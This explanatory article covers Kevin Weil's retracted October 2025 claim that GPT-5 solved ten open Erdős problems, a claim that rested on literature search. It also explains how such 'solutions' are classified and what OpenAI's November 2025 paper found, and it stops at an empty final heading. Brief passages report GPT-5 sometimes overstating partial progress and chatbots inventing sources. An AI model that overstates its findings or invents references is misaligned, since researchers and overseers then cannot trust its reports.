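# Kevin Weil's account of GPT-5 as a sparring partner, not an oracle, and OpenAI's claims about AI in mathematics before and after it

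## Background: Erdős problems, literature search and OpenAI for Science

Kevin Weil is an American technology executive who led OpenAI for Science, a team at the AI company OpenAI, from September 2025 until the company split it up in April 2026. In October 2025 he posted that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were already in published papers, and he deleted the post. Three months later he described the model much more modestly, and the news site The Decoder summed up his view of it as a sparring partner, not an oracle. OpenAI has kept announcing mathematical results since then, some far bigger than those claimed in the deleted post. To follow the arguments over these results, readers need some knowledge of Erdős's problems and of the quite different things people mean when they say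 a machine has solved one.

### Erdős and his problems

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who worked mainly in number theory, the study of whole numbers, and combinatorics, the study of how finite collections can be counted and arranged. He wrote more than 1,500 papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he lived out of a suitcase for years at a time and posed problems in papers and letters to colleagues around the world. He often offered a prize from his own pocket, $10 or $25 for a small problem and sometimes thousands of dollars for one he considered hard or important.

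Many of the problems take only a few lines to state. One of those on Erdős Problems, the website that now collects them, is a game. Two players take turns choosing whole numbers from 2 up to some limit, and nobody may choose a number that divides, or is a multiple of, one already chosen. One player wants a long game and the other a short one. How long can the first player make it last? A child could play this, yet the problem was still on the open list in December 2025. (Erdős also forgot to specify who moves first, which may change the answer.)

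A problem that is short to state may be easy or hard. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, has long objected to treating his list as a test of AI progress, partly because the problems differ so much in difficulty, in importance and in how hard anyone has tried to solve them. He repeats the objection in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), where he also notes that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until his site revived them. Others, such as the unit distance problem, had been studied in many papers. Problem 1089 is one of the obscure ones. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) points out that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers it, though the paper's authors seem not to have noticed that they had settled one of Erdős's questions.

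### What "open" means on Bloom's site

Bloom is a mathematician at the University of Manchester who works where number theory and combinatorics overlap. He started the list in early 2023 for his own use, because he struggled to keep track of which problems people had solved, and put it online so he could reach it from anywhere. ChatGPT wrote the site's code. Each problem has a page with its statement, notes on the relevant papers and a status label such as "open", "proved" or "solved".

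In August 2025 he added a comment section, and a community of professionals and hobbyists grew up around it. One of the most prolific commenters was Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who later started a public wiki that records what AI has contributed to each problem. In their part of OpenAI's *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke counted 685 open problems out of 1,105 at the end of October 2025. A year later the list had grown to 1,221 problems, of which 645 were open or unresolved, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026).

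The label "open" on this site reflects Bloom's current belief, as he explains in a disclaimer under each open problem. He warns that papers he has never seen may solve the problem in part or in full, and advises readers to search the literature before putting serious work into it. In the site's FAQ, he tells readers more bluntly not to assume that an "unsolved" problem is unsolved. Feng and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked for a published solution on the internet and did not find one. In ordinary mathematical usage, an open problem is one whose answer nobody knows, and specialists have usually tried for years to solve the famous ones without success. Some problems on the site are open in that sense too, but the label alone does not show which.

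Solutions to Erdős's problems can go unnoticed because he scattered the questions over decades of papers, and an author who answers one may never learn that he asked it. A solution can even predate the problem. An example that Marshall Hall published in 1947 disproves problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later. Reclassifying problems because of older solutions was routine before any AI company took an interest. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some of them only because somebody had rediscovered or verified an older proof.

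In a February 2026 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), Bloom said that whether a problem counts as "solved" is also somewhat a matter of taste, for instance when a proof covers all large numbers but leaves a finite computation for the small ones. He rewords some of Erdős's statements to make them easier to read, and asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed the content.

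### Four ways to "find a solution"

Suppose the site listed as open a toy question, much easier than the real ones. If you choose any 51 of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, must two of them form a fraction that cannot be simplified, such as 3/8, unlike 4/6, which simplifies to 2/3?

The answer is yes. The hundred numbers form fifty pairs of neighbours (1 and 2, 3 and 4, up to 99 and 100), so any fifty-one of them include both numbers from at least one pair. Any whole number that divides both neighbours also divides their difference, which is 1, so the fraction they form cannot be simplified.

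Now suppose somebody announces that an AI model has found a solution. Any of these events would fit the announcement:

- The model searched the web and turned up a 1962 paper with exactly this proof in it, perhaps in a paragraph that never mentions Erdős and uses the technical word "coprime" where the site talks about fractions. This is locating a published proof.
- The model produced the argument without consulting the 1962 paper, and a reader discovered the paper afterwards. This is rebuilding a known proof.
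- No paper answers the question, but one shows that 51 such numbers always include two neighbours, and another shows that neighbours never have a common divisor above 1. The model put the two together. The proof is new and its parts are old.
- Nobody had ever thought of sorting the numbers into pairs, and the pairing first appeared in the model's output. Mathematicians can now try the same trick on other questions. Here the model has supplied a new idea.

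Feng and colleagues encountered most of these cases in a single experiment. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a mathematics system that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems then listed as open. They found 13 answers that correctly addressed what Erdős had meant to ask. For five of the 13, Aletheia had located a published solution. For three more, it had produced a solution that the team later found had already been published. The other five seemed to be new, in whole or in part, though one followed immediately from published results. The team judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself. They had earlier counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they and outside experts searched old papers. This search took longer than checking whether the proofs were correct.

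The team read Aletheia's logs and saw no sign that it had copied the three published solutions directly. But the logs cannot rule out what the team calls "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model trained on a large share of the world's mathematical writing reproduces, without attribution, an argument it absorbed in training.

Distinguishing a new idea from a combination of old results is even harder. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques in new ways, and that even a famously difficult problem can be solved by a small adjustment that everyone had missed. Experts may need time to tell which they are looking at, so a judgment about novelty made on the day of an announcement is less reliable than one made months later.

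Contributors to Tao's wiki record things that are easier to observe: whether human involvement was significant, and whether comparable literature was known beforehand, was found afterwards or has not been found. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the wiki had around 80 entries for literature search and around 60 for AI working alone with no comparable literature identified.

### Reasoning models

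A large language model calculates how likely each token (roughly a word) is to come next in a text, and builds an answer by picking one token after another. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length before giving a final answer. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes such models as generating several possible outcomes and comparing them before choosing one. GPT-5 can work this way, and its more expensive version, GPT-5 Pro, may spend many minutes on one question.

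These models can also use tools. When a model's output contains a request for a tool, such as a literature search, the software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the text from which the model continues (Liu 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). The same product can therefore work out a proof or look one up, and a person who sees only the final answer may be unable to tell which happened.

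Expectations were high by the autumn of 2025. That July, an experimental OpenAI reasoning model had solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school pupils, a gold-medal score. Former medallists graded its proofs, while Google DeepMind's identical score was officially certified. Liu warns against reading too much into such contests. An Olympiad problem always has a solution within a fixed syllabus, and models can train on a large archive of past problems, whereas a research problem may have no solution that existing methods can reach.

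### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A small core program, the kernel, does the checking and, according to the Lean manual, nothing else. More elaborate software, including AI, can write the proof, and the kernel will still reject a false proof if that software makes a mistake. Mathematicians maintain a shared library called Mathlib, which holds much of undergraduate mathematics and a good deal of graduate material in this form. Proofs that depend on results outside Mathlib are laborious to translate into Lean, so the lack of a Lean version is weak evidence against an argument.

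When Lean accepts a proof, there is very little doubt that the formal statement follows from the standard axioms. But according to Lean's manual, the value of the check also depends on whether the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose someone translating the toy question types 50 instead of 100. The statement now concerns every way of choosing 51 different numbers from 1 to 50. No such choice exists, so the statement is automatically true, and Lean will accept a proof of a line or two.

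Real slips are subtler, and they are common. Aletheia gave 13 useful answers and another 50 that were technically correct but answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. Those proofs were in ordinary English, but a Lean check would not have caught this kind of error either. For problem 75, the site had copied Erdős accurately, and the flaw was in his own paper. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against part of this in their test of AI systems on 68 open problems. They fix each formal statement in advance, and their software rejects any submission that proves a different statement or adds assumptions. Where software had written the formal statement, Bloom still had to judge for himself whether it matched the original.

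Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is new or who deserves credit for it. A formal version of the pairing argument would pass whether or not the 1962 paper existed, and whether or not the person who posted the argument had used that paper.

### Weil and OpenAI for Science

Weil studied mathematics and physics at Harvard, then went to graduate school at Stanford, intending to become a high-energy physics researcher. He left with a master's degree to work in startups. According to the biography in OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025), he became a senior vice president at Twitter and then head of product at Instagram. He later joined OpenAI as chief product officer.

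Weil (2025) announced OpenAI for Science on 2 September 2025 in a thread on X. He wanted to build "the next great scientific instrument", an AI-powered platform that speeds up discovery. He planned to hire a small group of academics who were world-class in their fields, "completely AI-pilled" (convinced of AI's promise) and great science communicators. They would work with a few OpenAI researchers to prove that AI models were ready to accelerate fundamental science. The team therefore had a conclusion to demonstrate, and publicity was part of its job from the first day. By December OpenAI was advertising its ambition to "compress 25 years of scientific progress into 5".

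The thread called GPT-5 "clearly a new threshold" and offered four examples, drawn from mathematics, physics and biology. The mathematical one came from Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who knows the field of convex optimization, the study of how to find the lowest point of bowl-shaped functions. Bubeck had given GPT-5 Pro a paper with an unsolved question in it. After 17 minutes the model returned a proof of a better bound than the paper's, and Bubeck reported that he had checked the proof and found it correct. The only check that Weil's thread cited thus came from inside the company. Weil added that he would start working with Bubeck and OpenAI's synthetic data team, as an AI researcher, to learn the craft. (He has since left OpenAI, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*, covers the drug-chemistry company he went on to start.)

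Scientific American reports that Mark Sellke, a mathematician who co-wrote the count of open problems above, had recently taken leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI. In the autumn of 2025, he and Sawhney were using ChatGPT to look for forgotten solutions to problems on Bloom's list, and Weil's October post announced their results.

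## The October 2025 posts: what they claimed, who objected and how they were withdrawn

### From problem 339 to ten "unsolved" problems

One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, then at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's site when he came to problem 339. It looked too approachable to still be open. He had usually found published solutions to such problems by searching Google for long enough. This time he put the problem to ChatGPT, "and then it just told me there was a reference", he later told Scientific American. He contacted Mark Sellke at OpenAI, and together they looked for more such cases.

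Sébastien Bubeck, whose convex optimization example had featured in Weil's September thread, announced the find on X. He called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" and wrote that it "just solved" problem 339 "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". The end of the sentence makes clear that "solved" was a joke. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) prints the word in quotation marks, which makes the joke plainer, but the text that people copied at the time has none.

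The posts can be dated precisely because the identification number of a post on X encodes when it was sent. Users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, linked to several of the posts while arguing over them, and the site frontpage has a copy of their discussion. Based on those links, Bubeck posted at 01:17 Universal Time on 12 October, still the evening of 11 October in California, which is why eWeek dates the post to the 12th and Bubeck to the 11th.

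On Friday 17 October, at 16:42 Universal Time, Sellke attached Bubeck's post to one of his own, which he presented as an update. He wrote that, using "thousands of GPT5 queries", he and Sawhney had "found solutions to 10 Erdős problems that were listed as open", and he listed the problems by number. He said that GPT-5 had also found "significant partial progress" on 11 more problems, and that he and Sawhney had added this progress to Bloom's site. He noted at the end that Erdős's own paper on problem 827 contained an error, which the mathematicians Martínez and Roldán-Pensado had explained and fixed.

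Two senior colleagues shared the news that same Friday. Bubeck's new post opened with "Science revolution via AI has officially begun", and about 100,000 people viewed it, according to Marcus's *Erdosgate*. Weil attached Sellke's post to one of his own. "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", he wrote, "and made progress on 11 others", adding, "These have all been open for decades." Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* and Metz's New York Times report, *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can*, both give this wording. eWeek words the last sentence slightly differently, with the same meaning.

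| Post | Who found the solutions | Status of the problems | Signs that the solutions were old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck, 11 October | GPT-5 Pro | "listed as open" | "literature search"; solved "20 years ago" |
| Sellke, 17 October | "we", using GPT-5 | "listed as open" | the note on problem 827; Bubeck's post attached |
| Weil, 17 October | GPT-5 | "previously unsolved", "open for decades" | none in his own words; Sellke's post attached |

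Most of the damage came from replacing "listed as open" with "previously unsolved". A problem listed as open on a website may already have a published solution that someone can find by searching the literature, whereas "previously unsolved" means that no such solution existed.

Weil also changed the verb. Sellke had written that GPT-5 "found" partial progress, which can mean that it found existing work in the literature. Weil wrote that it "made" progress, which implies that the work was its own. He left out the two mathematicians and their thousands of queries, as if GPT-5 had worked alone. He also added the "decades", since Sellke had given no dates.

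Sellke's post was accurate but easy to misread on its own. He never used the words "literature", "search" or "published", and left that information to Bubeck's post, which he quoted. X shows a quoted post but not any post quoted inside it. Readers of Sellke's post could therefore see Bubeck's remark about literature search, but when Weil quoted Sellke, Weil's readers saw only Sellke's list of numbers underneath.

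### Bloom's correction and the deletions

Bloom, who owns and maintains the site, replied on X that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that the model had found papers that solved the problems, and that he hadn't known about them. The "open" status, he wrote, "only means I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Nusca (2025), in Fortune's *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, also quotes Bloom as saying that the model's "literature searching ability is already useful and impressive enough", so there was "no need to describe it as something it's not!"

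The Decoder reports that Bloom wrote "misinterpretation", but Nusca, eWeek, Sherwood News and Futurism all have "misrepresentation". They are very probably right, as Nusca and eWeek quote him at some length. The difference affects who is to blame, because a misrepresentation is a false account, whatever the person giving it believed, while "misinterpretation" suggests that somebody misread a sound statement. The second is much closer to Weil's explanation.

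At 19:36 Universal Time (12:36 p.m. in California), Weil called a critic "totally right" and wrote, "I actually misunderstood @MarkSellke's original post, embarrassingly enough". He said the result was "Still very cool" but that his post had used "not the right words", and that he would delete it because he thought it was too late to edit. Weil had made his claim, met objections and conceded the point less than three hours after Sellke's post.

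Bubeck took longer, deleting his Friday post the next day, 18 October. He apologized, saying he had not meant to mislead anyone and had thought the wording was clear. Nusca mentions apologies from OpenAI staff who had amplified Weil's claim. The Decoder reported that the original posts were "mostly deleted". "Mostly" is fair because Bubeck's joke of 11 October and Sellke's list stayed up long enough for Hacker News users to quote and link to both.

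Newspapers and websites placed the affair on the weekend of 18 and 19 October, when most people heard of it. They described Weil's job differently. Metz and Sherwood News called him OpenAI's vice president of science, Nusca called him vice president of OpenAI for Science, The Decoder called him a manager, and Futurism's headline called him a researcher. Some Hacker News users called him chief technology officer, a post he did not hold. He was not one of the mathematicians who had done the search.

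### Rivals, critics and the press

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied to Weil's post with "this is embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards", a pun on Shakespeare's phrase for a man blown up by his own bomb, or petard. The Decoder took him to mean that OpenAI had fallen for its own hype. Both men worked for OpenAI's competitors, and neither added any facts to what Bloom had said. Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of Hyperbolic Labs, wanted "better peer review" for claims that AI has discovered something in science or mathematics, as Landymore reported in Futurism's *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*.

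Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, criticized mainly Bubeck. He argued that solving a batch of open Erdős problems would have been an extraordinary achievement, and that claiming it required extraordinary evidence. By his own slightly simplified account, GPT-5 had crawled the web for solutions to problems that people had already solved. He also faulted the audience, detecting "a really big dose of people believing what they want to believe". A friend of his compared the affair to telling your girlfriend that you had figured out a problem when you had only googled it.

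Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, drew the broadest conclusion. In *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025), she cited the blunder as the latest sign that the company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". She wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own".

That last phrase is unfair to GPT-5. Sawhney says the model told him there was a reference, and Bloom's correction likewise says that it found references. The attribution to earlier mathematicians was there when the search ended, and it disappeared two posts later, when Weil rewrote Sellke's sentence. Landymore's remark that ChatGPT had copied "someone else's homework" goes wrong in the same way. Nor does a vice president's mistaken post tell anyone much about the distance to superintelligence, in either direction. (Bloomberg's headline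 for Olson's column carries a mark showing that the column itself needed a correction.)

The Decoder reported Terence Tao's view that AI's most immediate use in mathematics was to speed up tedious work such as literature searches, and that there had been only "isolated examples of progress" on hard questions. He thought AI might help to "industrialize" mathematics, though human experts would still need to review and classify what it produced. On this view, Sellke and Sawhney's result, unlike Weil's version of it, was a good example of what AI could do in October 2025.

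### Was the claim false?

Critics complained, often together, that the claim was false, that the people who posted it were careless, and that OpenAI habitually overstates its results. A false post by Weil would not by itself show that such posts were typical of the company.

Weil's defenders on Hacker News based their argument on the word "found". One argued that the wording was a bit unclear but far from incorrect, because GPT-5 did find solutions and the site had previously marked the problems as unsolved. On that reading, "previously unsolved" means that the problems had been on the list of open problems.

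Another user replied that if GPT-5 found existing solutions, the problems obviously weren't "previously unsolved". The rest of Weil's post makes the charitable reading even harder to accept. He wrote that the problems had "been open for decades", but Bloom only started his list in early 2023, so no problem can have been on it for decades. The sentence makes sense only as a claim that nobody had solved the problems, and that claim is false. Problem 339, for example, had a solution published about twenty years earlier. "Made progress on 11 others" is also false, for the reason given above.

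One user defended Weil more carefully, pointing out that the posts by Bubeck, Sellke and Weil were consistent when read in order. Bubeck announced that GPT-5 was good at literature search, Sellke reported ten more finds, and Weil invited people to look at a cool result. The user suggested that Weil might have had the whole chain in mind and forgotten that his own readers would see only his post. The user thought this was an easy mistake to make honestly and that the pile-on was a little unfair.

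But Weil did not say this. He said he had misunderstood Sellke, which means he did not have the chain in mind or had not taken it in. Context could at most have warned readers that his sentence was wrong.

In his Friday post, Bubeck wrote that researchers had "found" solutions, which was true in one sense. In January 2026, The Decoder described OpenAI's earlier claim to have "found" a solution as technically true. That is a reasonable description of Bubeck's wording, though not of Weil's "previously unsolved". But Bubeck framed the claim as a "science revolution", which led a great many people to believe something false, and he was in a good position to foresee that.

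### What each of them knew

Whether the two executives were careless, or something worse, depends on what they knew when they posted.

Sawhney and Sellke had run the search, so they knew what it had found. Sellke's phrase "listed as open" was accurate, and it is hard to fault him for more than putting the word "literature" only in an attachment.

Weil's claim to have misread Sellke is believable. A hurried reader who did not know how Bloom uses "open" could take Sellke's post for a list of new proofs. Deliberate deception would also have been easy to expose, because Weil attached the post that contradicted him, and anyone could look up its ten problem numbers on a public website whose owner was active on X. One Hacker News user invoked Hanlon's razor, the maxim that one should not put down to malice what incompetence explains. Weil's quick retreat also suggests an honest mistake.

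But the more sincere Weil's misreading was, the worse it reflects on his professional judgment. If he believed what he wrote, he believed that OpenAI's model had solved ten open problems at once. When a later model solved just one in January 2026, "more or less autonomously" by Tao's estimate, The Decoder treated it as a milestone. Weil announced ten such solutions less than three hours after he first had the chance to read about them. Sellke worked for the same company and could have corrected him with one message, and Bubeck's note about literature search was attached to the post Weil was sharing. Weil might also have found it odd that he learned through social media of what he must have thought was the biggest mathematical result in his company's history.

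Some of Weil's defenders called the reaction overblown, since people often make mistakes about their own work and are rarely mocked by a whole industry for it. Others replied that readers could fairly expect more from an executive of a leading AI company. One user had argued with people who took the post as proof that human-level AI was close or already here. When he raised doubts, they had the strong reply that an OpenAI executive surely knew more about it than he did. Another user was troubled less by Weil's mistake than by the lack of any process to catch it, since several senior people had endorsed the claim without a basic check. This seems the most serious form of the complaint about carelessness, because it doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking.

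A few users tried to shift part of the blame to Bloom. One asked what use a list of open problems was if a search could settle some of them. The label "open" is easy to misunderstand, but Bloom's disclaimer appears under every open problem, and people at a frontier laboratory could be expected to read it.

Six days earlier, Bubeck had told his followers that problem 339 was solved 20 years ago. The Decoder pointed out at the time that he knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still chose the ambiguous phrase. Bubeck's defence was that he had thought the phrase was clear, and this has some merit. He had called the model "superhuman" at searching the literature before anyone complained, so he didn't invent his enthusiasm for search in response to the criticism. He may well have thought that recovering ten papers deserved the word "revolution".

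Bubeck's earlier joke counts against him, though. It works only if readers first take "solved" in the ordinary sense and then learn that the truth is more modest, so he must have known on 11 October how people would first understand such a word. On 17 October he used a similar word but left out the clarification. Marcus wrote that he knew nobody who believed the explanation. Bubeck may not have intended to deceive anyone, but his wording still seems bound to mislead.

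### A habit of overstatement?

Marcus said in 2025 that "some things never change", citing OpenAI's 2019 announcement that a robot hand had "solved" the Rubik's cube. A neural network had learned to turn the cube with the hand's fingers, an impressive feat of dexterity, but a conventional program worked out which turns to make. Marcus found "solved" misleading. By his account, OpenAI refused to correct its presentation, and this was roughly the beginning of the end of his relationship with the company.

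The parallel is good for the choice of verb, since in both cases OpenAI described a real achievement with a word that most people would take to mean a different one requiring more intelligence. It doesn't extend to what happened next, because Weil conceded the error the same day and Bubeck deleted his post the day after.

Marcus also pointed out that Bubeck was first author of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which presented GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of an AI with general, human-like abilities. Marcus considers the paper oversold. Bubeck wrote it at Microsoft, so it may reflect on him but is weak evidence about OpenAI.

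Landymore connected Weil's post with what he called the "careless boosterism" of OpenAI and the wider industry, and recalled that OpenAI had promoted GPT-5 as having "PhD-level" intelligence although it still made mistakes on basic questions. A Hacker News user pointed to incorrect bar charts and a wrong explanation of how wings produce lift in the model's launch presentation, though these errors seem to reflect haste more than exaggeration.

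Weil's own September thread is a better example than any of these. In it he cited Bubeck's proof in convex optimization as one of four signs that GPT-5 had crossed a new threshold. In November OpenAI published a collection of such experiments and listed the proof among independent rediscoveries of known results. So twice within about ten weeks, the company had used mathematics to advertise GPT-5 and then had to describe the achievement more modestly. Two cases do not prove a policy, but a team set up to demonstrate that AI can accelerate science is likely to make errors that favour the product.

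Others were also tempted to exaggerate. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American in February 2026 that "certain corners of the Internet" had vastly overhyped every individual result up to then. Accusations of ignoring earlier work can also be hasty. During the October argument, a Hacker News user claimed that Google DeepMind had made the same mistake earlier in 2025 with a method for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) in fewer steps, because equally fast methods had been in print for decades. Other users correctly objected that the older work did not include DeepMind's result. The old methods placed tighter restrictions on what the grids could contain, so nobody could apply them repeatedly to the blocks of a larger grid, which was the point of DeepMind's method.

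When OpenAI reported a far stronger Erdős result in May 2026, Marcus called it "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, but still advised scepticism.

### The case for the search itself

The week after the deletions, Bubeck published a long post, which Marcus quotes in an update to his article. Bubeck acknowledged that he had caused "a lot of unnecessary confusion" and used one example to explain his excitement. "In short", he wrote, "it's not about AIs discovering new results on their own". He was excited that tools like GPT-5 could help researchers "navigate, connect, and understand our existing body of knowledge" in ways that had been impossible, or at least much slower. He wrote that he had "obviously meant" his line about problem 339 as tongue-in-cheek, but now recognized that the moment called for "a more serious tone".

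The statement is clear, and there would have been little to object to if he had published it on 17 October. It is less complete as an apology, because it explains the joke of 11 October but not the "science revolution" post of 17 October, which was the one that had misled people.

Bloom, who had corrected Bubeck's colleague, agreed with Bubeck that the search was valuable. "What it was able to do was surprising and useful", he told Metz about three months later. One of the papers was in German, and Bloom said he would never have found it on his own. In the twenty months to August 2025, problems on his site had moved from "open" to "solved" at a rate of five or six a month, including those solved by new proofs. After the first find, Sellke and Sawhney supplied nearly two months' worth in less than a week. Others then took up the method. Scientific American reported in February 2026 that AI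 had helped to move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, most of them through similar literature searches.

Some Hacker News users thought even "superhuman at literature search" too strong. One compared it to throwing dice a thousand times and posting about every double six. The October posts did lack a failure rate. Sellke mentioned thousands of queries and results on 21 problems, but he did not say how often GPT-5 had returned a paper that was irrelevant or did not exist. Another user, who relied on chatbots for deep searches of academic work, estimated that about half the sources they gave him were invented.

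He still used them. He said that a false lead took up only minutes of his time, and that about a quarter of the results were papers he might otherwise never have found. The unreliability implied by the dice comparison matters less in a search than in a list of claimed proofs, because a person can usually tell fairly quickly whether a paper exists and is on the right subject. Deciding whether it settles Erdős's question takes longer and requires someone with training like Sawhney's or Sellke's.

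## The November 2025 paper: what GPT-5's literature search had found

On 20 November 2025, almost five weeks after the deletions, OpenAI published a full account of the work behind the posts. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* is an 89-page collection of case studies by fourteen authors. Seven worked for OpenAI, including Weil, Bubeck and Sellke. The others came from universities and laboratories, among them Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist who had been trying the model on his own research. The ten solutions Weil had announced appear in the chapter on literature search. A separate chapter presents new results, and its only Erdős problem is number 848, which was not one of the ten.

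### How the search worked

Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 every problem listed as open, using the same prompt each time. The prompt included a link to the problem's page, or a screenshot of it, and an instruction to search the internet for a solution or partial progress even though the site listed the problem as open.

They typed some queries into ChatGPT. For the rest, they used OpenAI's programming interface and internal tools, which let them query many problems in parallel and have GPT-5 filter the answers. Then they checked the references themselves. They expect anyone could get similar results for a single problem with ordinary ChatGPT.

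They don't give the number of problems searched, but 685 were still open at the end of October, so it must have been about 700. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* they report:

- published solutions to ten problems (for problem 883, to the second of its two parts)
- noteworthy partial progress, in existing papers, on ten more
- a misprint in the statement of problem 1041

Sellke's October post had counted eleven partial results. The misprint may be the eleventh.

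The search produced something useful for about 3% of the problems. For most of the others, "nothing found" may well have been the right answer. GPT-5 probably missed some published solutions, though nobody knows how many. When Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on the open list that December, eight of its thirteen useful answers had already been published, and it is unlikely that all eight problems had been added to the list since October.

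Sawhney and Sellke write that the references were generally accurate and easy to verify. They never saw GPT-5 falsely claim to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. This partly supplies the failure rate missing from the October posts. But GPT-5 had filtered many of the answers before anyone read them, which may have removed invented papers, and Sawhney and Sellke don't report how many answers it discarded.

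Bloom, Tao and others soon began posting unsuccessful AI searches on the site as well. Sawhney and Sellke call such a post a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution.

### Problem 1043, step by step

Erdős posed problem 1043 in 1958, in a paper with Herzog and Piranian that contained fifteen other problems. Choose some points in the plane. Now shade every place where the distances to all the chosen points, multiplied together, come to 1 or less. Must there be a direction in which the shaded region is at most 2 wide? (Formally, the points are the roots of a polynomial f with leading coefficient 1, the region is the set of complex numbers z with |f(z)| ≤ 1, and the width is the length of the region's shadow on a line.)

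Two examples fit Erdős's guess. With one point, the region is a disc of radius 1, which is exactly 2 wide in every direction. With two points 2 apart, it is a figure of eight about 2.83 long and 1 across.

Five points at the corners of a regular pentagon give a counterexample. Suppose each corner is at distance 1 from the centre. At distance r from the centre towards any corner, the product of the distances to the five points is |r⁵ − 1|, which stays at or below 1 until r⁵ reaches 2, at r ≈ 1.149. The region where the product is at most 1 therefore contains a star with five spokes of that length, whose tips form a larger regular pentagon. A regular pentagon's width in any direction is at least 1.809 times the distance from its centre to a corner. The region is therefore at least about 2.08 wide in every direction, so the answer is no.

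The mathematician Christian Pommerenke published a stronger example in 1961. He took a five-pointed star from one of his earlier papers and used a general theorem to show that regions of Erdős's kind can come as close to it as one likes. The resulting region is more than 2.386 wide in every direction. He also proved that every such region is less than 3.3 wide in at least one direction. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1043*, a page in the company's library of formally stated conjectures, gives this bound alongside his answer.

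Pommerenke's answer is easy to miss because it takes up one sentence between two theorems. He calls the smallest width b, gives the figure 2.386 and cites "Problem 10a" of a numbered reference without restating the question. The star is in a 1959 German-language paper whose title is about the "capacity" of plane sets, a different measure of their size. Even the reviewer for MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematics reviews, overlooked the remark. The number 1043 doesn't help in finding it either, because Bloom's site assigned that number decades later.

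However, Erdős named two papers in a later survey in which Pommerenke had dealt with the 1958 problems, and a patient reader could have found the sentence by going through Pommerenke's work line by line. GPT-5 found it, then translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could verify them. Scientific American's *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes, Math Puzzles* describes the find as a few lines in a German paper from the 1960s, conflating the two papers.

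### How well hidden were the other answers?

Problem 515 asks whether a certain integral stays finite along some path to infinity. The answer is in a 1984 paper by John Lewis, John Rossi and Allen Weitsman about subharmonic functions, a broader class than the one Erdős had asked about. They mention neither Erdős nor his problem, and they write the integral, the problem's most recognizable feature, in different notation. Their theorem covers Erdős's case only if their definition allows functions to equal minus infinity at some points, and GPT-5 pointed out the passages that show it does. GPT-5 later found the connection noted on page 27 of a 256-page survey as well.

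For problem 750, GPT-5 had to add a step to a published result. The problem is whether certain complicated networks can have, in every piece of m points, nearly m/2 points with no links between them. Erdős had co-written a 1982 paper on a slightly different question, which showed that nearly all the m points can be split into two groups with no links inside either group. The larger group must contain nearly m/2 points or more, which answers the question. GPT-5 made this easy deduction unprompted during the search, which an ordinary search engine could not have done.

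Finding the solution to Problem 339, which started the effort, was less impressive. Sawhney and Sellke stress that Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed the problem in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, so sorting through the citations would take a person a very long time. But Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne put Erdős's name in the title of their 2003 paper, *A proof of two Erdos' conjectures on restricted addition and further results*, and stated the problem in its abstract. The main obstacle was probably that the paper uses the specialist term "restricted addition" where Bloom's site has "distinct elements". GPT-5 Pro found the answer on the first query, but a person who knew the term might have found it nearly as fast.

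The statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy gave the model a harder test of searching across fields. He had helped to prove a new theorem in geometry and wanted to know where else it might apply. Given only the statement and some context, GPT-5 pointed to a well-known computer science paper from 2000 on choosing between several goals at once. The link looked so unlikely that he could have mistaken it for an invention, but it was real, and it led him and his colleagues to extend their theorem. In OpenAI's *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead* (2025), a podcast released on the same day as the paper, Weil told a more colourful story in which a researcher in optimization received a forgotten German doctoral thesis, from economics "or something". Weil warned that he might have the details wrong, and the closest case in the paper is Zhivotovskiy's.

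### Problem 848 and its human share

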